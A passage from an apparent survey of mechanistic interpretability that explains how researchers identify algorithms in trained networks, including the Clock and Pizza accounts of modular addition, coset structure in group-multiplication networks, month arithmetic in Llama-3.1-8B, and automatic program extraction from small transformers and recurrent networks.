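Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call these the memorising predictor and the generalising predictor. They found both in regression, classification and a task about drawing balls from urns. When the number of tasks was intermediate, networks first generalised, then switched to memorising as training continued.

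The proposed explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, and training tends to find simple solutions first. A formula based on this trade-off, with three fitted parameters, treats the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. It predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. However, the formula describes behaviour, and a network could produce the same average without computing either predictor separately.

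Prompt length can also change the solution. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) analysed a transformer with two identical layers of linear attention and two coefficients to infer. With fewer than 15 pairs in the prompt, the best weights only rescale the gradient along each direction. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, which no standard version of gradient descent would have suggested.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) looked inside the network for the mechanisms behind such strategies. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before, according to one of K tables of probabilities. The networks used four strategies, depending on K and the length of training. Each strategy either estimated the probabilities from the prompt or identified which stored table had produced it,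 using either single symbols or neighbouring pairs.

Gibson and colleagues replaced the information on one connection at a time with its average, and identified a different circuit for each strategy. The network used an induction head to generalise from pairs. It memorised from pairs by building a summary of the whole prompt and using this to adjust its later layers. But in a simplified model, the second type of circuit could also generalise to new tables, so a transformer could make the best possible predictions by either mechanism.

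### Candidates beyond linear regression

Classification tasks suggest other candidates from statistics. In *Softmax ≥ Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) gave one-layer transformers labelled points on a sphere and asked for the label of a new point. They proved that softmax attention can take a gradient step in a transformed space where similarity falls off with distance, using a step size that depends on the prompt. Trained networks behaved much like this construction. The step amounts to a vote among the labelled points, in which those nearest the new point count most. "Gradient descent" and "weighted vote" can therefore describe the same computation, in which case a test that supports one also supports the other.

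Zhang and Cao proved that a transformer can perform a form of logistic regression, a standard method for two-class problems, with one step of normalised gradient descent per layer. They also proved that training can produce such a layer, but only when the layer is trained to imitate a gradient step. They then apply this one layer repeatedly. The result therefore doesn't show that a network would learn the algorithm without such guidance.

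In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) gave their network no such guidance. They trained a transformer with linear attention to fill in missing blocks of matrices, a problem that includes regression as a special case. Working through the trained network's algebra, they found that it used the same update rule in three settings, including one that split the data across several machines. They then proved that the rule converges at a second-order rate when all the data are available. The candidate therefore came from the trained network itself, and they compared it with known methods afterwards.

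## Algorithms read from a network's weights and activations

Lutz and colleagues could find their update rule by working through the network's algebra because linear attention only multiplies and adds. Most networks also contain non-linear parts, such as ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into 0. With these networks, researchers usually start from a regularity in the weights or activations, then work out a procedure that could use it. The best-known case is modular addition, adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, the modulus is 12, so 8 + 6 gives 2.

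### Circles in the embeddings

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, using 30 percent of the possible pairs. The network quickly memorised these pairs and got most others wrong, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it learned to answer nearly all of them correctly. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The network had learned a different algorithm from the obvious one, which adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more.

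The researchers applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence of values into waves, to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each number when it enters the network. A wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number goes from 0 to 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Attention patterns and neuron activations were also periodic.

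A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency place every number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle θa = 360° × ka/113. Angles wrap around after a full turn, just as sums do in modular addition, so Nanda and colleagues proposed the following algorithm, now usually called the Clock:

1. The embeddings represent a and b by the cosines and sines of θa and θb.
2. The attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
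   cos(θa + θb) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb
   sin(θa + θb) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb
3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score
   cos(θa + θb − θc) = cos(θa + θb) cos θc + sin(θa + θb) sin θc.
4. The network adds the scores from all frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

Step 3 is easy for a network because the weights can store cos θc and sin θc. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

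For 8 + 6 on an ordinary clock with frequency 1, the angles are 240° and 180°. The identities give a cosine of (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5 and a sine of (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the angle for 2. But 1 and 3 score almost as high as 2, so a small error could change the answer. Adding another frequency helps because numbers that are neighbours on one circle can be far apart on another.

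| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Score at frequency 5 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

### Evidence for the Clock

The best evidence comes from the weights that lead from the 512 MLP neurons to the 113 possible answers. They read almost entirely from ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine direction for each of the five frequencies. The cosine or sine of the summed angle explained more than 90 percent of the variance in the activations along each direction. Unlike a probe, these weights are part of the network, so the network uses what they read.

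Nanda and colleagues also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores greatly increased the error, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 percent. When they erased the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

The algorithm also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the five frequencies contributed at each stage of training. Their contribution grew for thousands of passes while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy then rose suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what the network had memorised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, says researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely in grokking. It also notes that researchers typically derive the measures from the finished mechanism and then apply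 them to earlier stages, so they need to know the final algorithm first.

The account is better at describing what the MLP layer computes than at explaining how ReLU neurons multiply. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) retested it step by step in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, which proposes axioms that any such account should meet. The account matched the network on all test inputs when they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. The match failed completely when they instead rounded the values from the middle step to one decimal place and compared them directly. The network seems to follow the identities only approximately.

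### The same circles with a different algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that circular embeddings do not determine which algorithm a network uses. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with fixed attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. Both kinds learned circular embeddings and answered every pair correctly. But the Clock algorithm multiplies the two inputs together, which fixed attention can't do, and the fixed-attention network's scores did not fit the Clock.

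Zhong and colleagues proposed that this network averages the two points on the circle. The coordinates of the midpoint are

x = (cos θa + cos θb)/2 = cos((θa − θb)/2) · cos((θa + θb)/2)
y = (sin θa + sin θb)/2 = cos((θa − θb)/2) · sin((θa + θb)/2).

Squaring x and y and adding them gives x² + y² = cos²((θa − θb)/2), because the squares of the cosine and sine of (θa + θb)/2 add up to 1. The midpoint's distance from the centre is therefore |cos((θa − θb)/2)|. If the two points are opposite each other, θa − θb is 180° and the distance is cos 90° = 0. On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both midpoints fall on the centre, so the network can't distinguish these sums using the midpoint alone.

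For other pairs, the midpoint determines the sum. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210°, and the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies at 30°. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides. Each answer has its own line, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the circle, so Zhong and colleagues called this the Pizza algorithm.

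The network must identify the line regardless of which side the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, each of which can be computed by two ReLU neurons. One version uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which doubles the angle. For 8 and 6, the midpoint is (−0.75, −0.43), so |x| − |y| is 0.32. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.61. The point (0.32, 0.61) lies at 63°, close to 60°, the angle for 2.

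The resulting score for an answer c is

|cos((θa − θb)/2)| · cos(θa + θb − θc),

which is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. To test this formula, the researchers replaced the embeddings with a single circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained 99 percent of the variance in the scores of the network with fixed attention, compared with 75 percent for the Clock formula. With one circle, this network got only 32.8 percent of the sums right, and it failed completely at certain differences between a and b. It makes up for this weakness by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another.

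### Telling Pizza from Clock

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to sort trained networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. In the Pizza algorithm, only the sum of the embeddings matters, so changing either has the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the value of the other, so the two effects usually differ.

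The other measure, distance irrelevance, is the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by the score's spread across all pairs. In the Pizza algorithm, a − b largely determines the score, so the ratio is low.

| Measure | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Ordinary attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 99% | 33% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

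Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the main sign of the Pizza algorithm and high gradient symmetry as a reason to rule out the Clock algorithm. High gradient symmetry is unsurprising in a network with fixed attention, because its attention layer only adds the embeddings.

They then varied attention gradually from fixed to ordinary. Networks with mostly fixed attention ran the Pizza algorithm, and those with mostly ordinary attention ran the Clock. The transition was fairly sharp. In wider networks, it occurred closer to fully ordinary attention, possibly because their linear layers are more capable. After several tries, the researchers found a very wide network with entirely ordinary attention that met their criteria for a Pizza. Some networks may combine both algorithms by using different circles in different ways.

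These results cover only the networks whose embeddings contained nearly perfect circles, which were 34 percent of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks for later.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same general procedure. They started from a textbook result, the Chinese remainder theorem, which says that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, one can add separately for each factor and combine the results. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 leaves remainder 2 after division by 3 and remainder 2 after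 division by 4, and the only number from 0 to 11 that fits both is 2.

Early experiments seemed to support this candidate, because networks preferred frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency along with others that don't divide it, and the neurons behaved much the same at all frequencies. The theorem also offers no such shortcut for a prime modulus such as 113. The researchers therefore loosened the candidate so that a neuron picks out numbers that are similar in a certain sense, instead of numbers with the same remainder.

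For example, with modulus 13, a neuron whose input is a cosine wave of frequency 5 fires most strongly for 0, then for 5 and 8, then for 3 and 10, and weakly for 2 and 11. These numbers are neighbours if one counts around the circle in steps of 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Many answers are consistent with one neuron's activation, but neurons with other frequencies pick out different sets, and the correct answer stands out where the sets overlap.

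They proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in trained networks followed this pattern across moduli of very different sizes. They also replaced first-layer neurons with pure waves in networks with up to four layers, and many kept perfect accuracy. Deeper layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula.

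This is good evidence that waves are common to Clock and Pizza networks, but the evidence for the remainder theorem as the underlying algorithm is weaker. Any ReLU neuron that receives a single wave fires on a run of neighbours in this sense, so finding approximate cosets adds little evidence beyond finding waves. The template also doesn't specify whether a network multiplies or averages, which is what Zhong and colleagues measured. The researchers also don't know why a network with one hidden layer and no trained embeddings uses all the available frequencies, while adding either another layer or trained embeddings reduces the number to a handful.

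### Combining permutations

Modular addition is a group, a set whose elements can be combined in pairs and in which every element has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 permutations (rearrangements) of five objects form another group. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order can affect the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Clock to any finite group. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the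 trace is 2cos(θa + θb − θc), twice the Clock's score.

For a network trained on the permutations, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Removing the part of the scores they did not explain reduced the error by 70 percent. Other networks used different representations, even when only their random starting weights differed. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general algorithm but that its details vary somewhat arbitrarily from one network to another.

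Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. Their candidate began with a histogram of one neuron's inputs, which had only a few distinct values. Permutations with the same value belonged to the same coset. A coset is the set obtained by combining every element of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one) with one fixed element. They then searched all 156 subgroups for the best match to each neuron. Across 228 networks, including some trained on permutations of six objects, more than 99 percent of neurons showed at least some of this coset structure, and most showed it almost perfectly.

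The simplest kind of neuron helps check whether the combined permutation moves an object from position 1 to position 5. The permutation that acts first moves the object from 1 to some position k, and the other moves an object from some position m to 5. The combined permutation therefore moves the object from 1 to 5 exactly when k = m. The network can check this by giving each position a different value, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracting the value for m from the value for k, which gives 0 only if k = m. By checking all 25 combinations of starting and final positions, the network can identify the whole permutation.

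A single ReLU neuron can't fully recognise a match, because it outputs 0 for negative differences as well as for a match. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would do better if absolute values replaced ReLU, although it had never trained with them. The error fell, and accuracy remained perfect. They saw no reason to expect this improvement if the network were multiplying matrices. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0 percent, while reversing both had no effect.

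They also found no sign of matrix multiplication in the network, except in a representation that uses only 1 and −1. Much of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues also fits the coset account. For example, the scores would also track the traces if the network were counting how many cosets two permutations have in common.

### Fitting the two accounts together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both earlier teams had overlooked. One important representation of the 120 permutations assigns each permutation a matrix that acts on vectors with four coordinates. Each matrix rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. The trained networks contain such sets of vectors.

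This explains how there could be evidence for both accounts. For a permutation x, a neuron's input includes the term b·ρ(x)a, where a is a fixed vector and b is one of the five vectors. This term equals ρ(x)ᵀb·a, and ρ(x)ᵀb is always one of the same five vectors, so the term can take at most five values. Permutations that give the same value form a coset. The neuron's weights therefore come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found, and its inputs are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

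To check their explanation, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a given network. Testing every input gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so an explanation helps here only if it shortens the proof. Their program ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks trained on five objects. They could not get useful guarantees from the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55 percent of networks, the explanation may be incomplete, or the proof method may give too low a minimum. The program guarantees a network's outputs, so it supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly.

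### A logic problem solved by trying everything

Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, a problem with a standard efficient algorithm, but the network's weights and activations suggested a cruder one. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula such as "(p or q) and (q or not r)" true. The standard algorithm follows implications. For example, "p or q" means that if p is false, q must be true. If p being true implies that p is false, and p being false implies that p is true, no choice works.

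The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, and the network classified 99.76 percent of test formulas correctly. Attention in the first layer collected the two parts of each clause at the position of the second part. In the final layer, only 34 of the 512 MLP neurons had a meaningful effect on the answer, and all 34 pushed it towards "satisfiable". Their activity depended on which true and false values for the variables satisfied the formula. One neuron might respond to formulas that hold when p and q are true and the other variables are false.

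This suggested that the network checks every possible assignment of true and false to the variables. Five variables allow only 32 assignments, so 34 neurons can cover them, with most neurons responding to more than one. If any neuron is strongly active, the network outputs "satisfiable". The method would soon become impractical with more variables, since each additional one doubles the number of assignments.

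Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, a neuron fires if any choice from its own list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, because certain choices sometimes made a neuron less active when they satisfied the formula. The trees correctly predicted which neurons were active for about 82 percent of formulas, compared with 69 percent for the lists. But the lists were better at predicting the network's final answer, with over 99 percent agreement, so checking only the answers would have favored the less accurate description of the neurons.

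### Counting months in base 10

The work on modular addition also suggested a candidate algorithm for how language models count months. Earlier research had found that they represent months and weekdays in circles, so a model might find the month six months after August by moving around a circle of 12. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the model first adds 6 and 8 (for August) to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February.

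They used DAS to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. At the final token of the question, the first two were clearly present just before the MLP in layer 18, and the answer appeared just after it. The circle of months did not reliably appear at that token until layers 22 to 25, so it seems to play no part in the addition.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two candidates. When researchers copied Llama's internal result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, Llama tended to output 14. If it had moved around a circle of 12, the result would have been the same as for any other question whose answer is February, and could not have indicated 14. Llama also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer, such as 3 and 15 for two questions whose answer is March. Across all month questions, it output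 the predicted sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting cases where the number was exactly 100 too high (perhaps because the sums in month questions never need a hundreds digit). Copying in the other direction also worked, so the result of "6 + 8 =" could make Llama answer a month question with "February".

The intervention also helped to explain Llama's mistakes. When Llama gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the copied result still produced the correct sum (here, 30) or its equivalent in 63 percent of interventions. In these cases Llama had apparently added correctly but then failed to convert the sum into a month.

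Llama does use circles in the addition, but with the periods of ordinary decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on addition problems and found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. By changing activations along these circles, they could also steer Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours, although the changes had to be large. They traced much of the computation to 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, each linked to one of these periods. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while disabling all the other MLP neurons in that layer reduced it only to 86 percent.

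The experiments cover only one model and questions that count forwards, so the mechanism might differ for questions like "four months before July". Feucht and colleagues did not study how Llama turns 14 into February, which is the only step where the 12-month cycle matters.

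## Programs extracted from a network automatically

Stander and colleagues arrived at the coset algorithm for permutations after noticing that a histogram had only a few distinct values. Program extraction automatically turns a trained network into readable code, so that finding an algorithm depends less on what a person happens to notice. Someone still has to choose the programming language and the operations to look for, and most methods require a particular kind of network.

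### Rewriting a transformer as a program

Huang and colleagues extract programs from small transformers with the same design as GPT-2, trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrite the whole network as a program with the same outputs, then remove as much of the program as they can.

The language D-RASP (Decompiled RASP) keeps RASP's basic operations but uses softmax attention, so a position can attend more to some positions than to others instead of only marking which ones to attend to. A program starts with two variables, "token" and "pos", which record the token at each position and the position's number.

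The first layer shows how the rewriting works. Each token enters the network as the sum of a vector for the token and a vector for its position. An attention head compares this sum at one position with the sum at another. Multiplying out the comparison gives four terms (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position), and each term becomes one "select" line. The first of them uses the matrix

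A = EᵀQᵀKE,

where E contains the token vectors, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. A has one row and one column for each token, so a person can look up how strongly any token attends to any other. Rotating the residual stream would change E, Q and K but not A, so the stream's arbitrary coordinates no longer matter.

The program stores the head's output as two new variables, the averaged tokens and the averaged positions, instead of adding it to the residual stream. Later layers do the same with every variable so far, which makes the program very large. With four heads, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the last layer of a four-layer network starts with 2,000. Each head in that layer can compare any two variables, and these comparisons alone take 16 million lines. The full translation of one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

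Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides the residual stream by a number that depends on everything in the stream at that position, so the sums no longer split into separate terms. Huang and colleagues assume that dividing by a fixed number would work almost as well, and they train these fixed numbers to keep the outputs close to the original. The translation is exact if the assumption holds exactly. The assumption is plausible because Baroni and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning can make language models satisfy it with little loss of performance.

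### Cutting the program down

Causal pruning removes the parts of the program that have little effect on the outputs. For each connection in the network, the procedure trains a switch between 0 and 1. At 1, the connection carries its usual information. At 0, it carries a constant that is the same for every input. Training minimises

difference from the network's outputs + λ × expected number of connections kept,

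where a larger λ gives a shorter program. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the procedure first prunes connections between whole heads and layers. It then expands only what remains into separate variables and prunes again.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90 percent of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network have the same most likely token at every position scored in training. If several programs pass, the researchers keep the shortest. They chose the threshold by common sense, and a successful program can still disagree with the network on up to one input in ten.

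The other lines contain learned matrices and MLP functions. The procedure tries to replace each one with a primitive, a simple operation from a hand-written library, and keeps the replacement if accuracy stays high enough. One primitive attends to the position just before the current one, and another keeps only the largest entry of a list. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 percent of "select" operations and 19 percent of MLP functions. A person has to interpret the remaining operations and functions from simplified matrices or from their responses to sample inputs, so this last step is only partly automatic.

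Primitives can also make a program less accurate. For a network that finds the majority in each of three interleaved strings, they reduced the match from 92 to 80 percent, so the more readable version no longer met the researchers' criterion.

### Copying with an induction head

One network learned to copy a list in which no token repeats. With plainer names and without the rules for special markers, its extracted program is:

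```
before   = select(pos, pos, key == query - 1)
previous = aggregate(before, token)
match    = select(previous, token, key == query)
next     = aggregate(match, token)
```

The first two lines record, at each position, which token came just before it. For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, this gives:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| previous | start marker | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

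Suppose the network has already copied 14 and 23. The current token is 23, so the third line selects the position where "previous" is 23. That position contains 6, which the fourth line retrieves as the next token to write. When the current token is the separator, a special rule retrieves the first token of the list. After 9, no ordinary token is left to retrieve, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops the copying.

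This is how an induction head works. A head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the current token as its query and those records as its keys, so it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. This network has the two layers the mechanism requires, with one head in each. Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022, and such heads also occur in full-sized language models.

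Zhou and colleagues had already proposed the same program for this task from their theory of length generalisation. The extraction procedure did not start from that program, but its library of primitives contains both comparisons the program makes. The library probably doesn't explain the result, because the learned matrices show the same patterns when Huang and colleagues only round them and leave the primitives out. A network trained to copy lists backwards gave a mirror-image program, which retrieves the token that came before the current one.

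### Counting brackets

Another network handles brackets nested up to four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. After each symbol, it has to indicate everything that may come next. The extracted program has only four lines. The first averages over all tokens so far, which gives the shares of a's, b's and the start marker. The second passes these shares through an MLP function, and the last two turn the result into a yes or no for each possible continuation. The function follows three rules:

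- "a" may come next if share(a) − share(b) < 4 × share(start).
- "b" may come next if share(a) > share(b).
- The string may end if share(a) = share(b).

As in the RASP program for histograms, the start marker provides a unit for counting.

| String so far | share(start) | share(a) | share(b) | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaab | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | a or b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
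| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | a or the end |

No primitive fitted the MLP function, so Huang and colleagues worked out the rules from its responses to sample inputs.

Yang and Chiang's bracket program also records whether closing brackets have ever outnumbered opening ones. The extracted program keeps no such record and doesn't need one, because the network was trained only on valid strings and the researchers compared the program with the network only on valid strings. On invalid strings, the program might not describe the network at all.

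The method worked less well at other depths. At depths 2 and 12, the extracted programs weight a's and b's differently and need more complicated rules to compensate. At depth 3, the method failed because the network needed its layer normalisation.

### Which networks can be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. The tasks included copying, sorting and formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The table covers the network that generalised best for each task.

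| Type of task | Correct on longer inputs? | Networks decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal language | Yes | 9 of 14 |
| Formal language | No | 0 of 3 |

Pruning often made the programs much shorter. The 16,201,616-line translation of a network that finds the most frequent letter in a string shrank to three lines, which compute each letter's share of the string and output the letter with the largest share. The translation of a one-layer network for the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to a program equivalent to those three lines.

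The successes are good evidence that some networks that generalise to longer inputs use short programs. The failures are harder to interpret because they all occurred when fixing the divisor in layer normalisation changed the outputs too much, and a network that depends on this division might still follow a simple procedure. For example, the method succeeded for strings with an even number of a's but failed for strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of four, although both networks generalised perfectly. Theory predicts one of the five failures among generalising networks, since C-RASP cannot express the language involved.

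Some networks may also fail to decompile because their behaviour on long inputs is too erratic for any short program to match. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and compared their outputs with the programs' outputs only at the training lengths. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, the match stayed near zero, so even their correct answers seem to come from a complicated computation.

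### How much the program changes

A method that gave a different program each time would be of little use, so the researchers trained ten networks per task, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They then counted how many different programs and pruned networks resulted.

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
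|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copy backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Four of the eight tasks have fewer programs than pruned networks, because a program doesn't specify which head or layer carries out a step. The table also weakens the case for a link between decompiling and generalising. Three networks that generalised on copying without repeated pairs could not be decompiled, and two networks for interleaved majorities could be decompiled but did not generalise.

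Changing λ made less difference. For 17 of 21 networks, every successful pruning run produced either part of the chosen pruned network or an extension of it. For 10 of the 21, all runs produced the same program.

Two programs extracted for the same task can be very different, as in the task of copying a list in which no pair of adjacent tokens repeats. Single tokens can repeat, so an induction head that matches only one token can attend to the wrong place. In the list 1, 2, 1, 3, the token 1 occurs twice, and only the pair (2, 1) identifies the place before the 3. One extracted program combines each token with the two before it into a single variable, with an entry for every possible triple. It then finds the triple whose first two tokens are the two most recently written. The other program has no such variable and uses only attention.

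The second program comes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) at step 3,300 of training. It matched that checkpoint on 99 percent of inputs, while the first program matched the finished network on 91 percent. The network may have changed its method late in training, or it may have contained both mechanisms and pruning kept a different one each time. Pruning can't show which explanation is right, because it finds parts that are enough to reproduce the outputs and can discard a second mechanism that does the same job, like the backup heads in GPT-2.

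Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because its training data are so varied. They consider it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks, but they haven't tested this.

### From recurrent networks to Python

Other extraction methods train a network specifically so that they can extract a program from it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, do this with small recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Their method, MIPS (Mechanistic-Interpretability-based Program Synthesis), has four steps:

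1. Search for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. Simplify its weights. Rotating or stretching the hidden state, with matching changes to the weights, leaves the outputs the same, so the method looks for coordinates in which many weights are zero or whole numbers.
3. Collect the hidden states and group them into clusters. The network then becomes a finite state machine, a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input.
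4. Label the clusters with bits or whole numbers, and search for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. This search is known as symbolic regression.

The labels come from the geometry of the clusters. If the hidden states cluster at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5. Subtracting 0.2 from each value and dividing by 1.5 gives the labels 1, 2, 4 and 5.

For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. With clearer names, the central lines of the resulting Python program are:

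```
output = carry ^ x ^ y
carry  = (carry + x + y > 1)
```

Here x and y are the current digits, and ^ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. With a carry of 1 and the digits 1 and 0, the program outputs 0 and carries 1, just as in written addition. Michaud and colleagues used verification software to prove that the program correctly adds any two binary numbers. They compared the program with the network only on test inputs, where the two agreed, so the proof doesn't extend to the network.

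The second step makes the extracted program much easier to read. For a network that sums the last five numbers, the program extracted without this step had lines such as "next_a = -b+c+190", while the program extracted with it stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The two programs differ only in their coordinates.

MIPS found a perfect program for 32 of 62 tasks that its recurrent networks had learned perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo, given only input-output examples and three attempts per task, solved 30 but missed 13 that MIPS solved. This comparison measures how well each method writes working programs, but provides little evidence of how well MIPS explains networks.

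MIPS assumes that the hidden states are discrete and that a short formula connects them. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted. On other tasks, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored continuous quantities. MIPS also failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. A transformer can find the most frequent letter with a three-line program because attention computes proportions directly, so how simple a task looks depends partly on the architecture.

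### Transformers built to be readable

In 2023 Friedman and colleagues introduced Transformer Programs, transformers designed to be translated directly into code. Each module stores its output as a separate variable instead of adding it to a shared residual stream, and training determines which variables later modules read. These selections start out soft, so gradient descent can adjust them, and become definite by the end of training. The variables can usually take only a limited set of values.

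*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) adapted this design to ordinary numbers. In its Discrete Transformer, each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP usually combines just two numbers. During training, a temperature setting falls from 10 to 0.1, which gradually turns mixtures into single choices.

After training, the extraction procedure tests whether each attention head always attends a fixed number of positions back or selects the largest or smallest value in a recent stretch. It uses symbolic regression to find a formula for each MLP, then works backwards from the output to assemble the program. Some heads matched neither pattern, but Zhang and colleagues found that these had little effect or duplicated other heads.

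In one task, the network has to tell whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The raw program contained constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but algebra reduced it to

y = x_t + x_{t−1} − 2 x_t x_{t−1},

where x_t is the current bit and x_{t−1} the one before. This gives 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They were 99 percent accurate on binary addition and 98 percent on balanced brackets, but only 67 percent on dividing binary numbers by 3 and 2 percent on simulating motion in a magnetic field. They also made small errors on five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS cannot handle. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks such as recognising palindromes, whose rules their formula search could not express.

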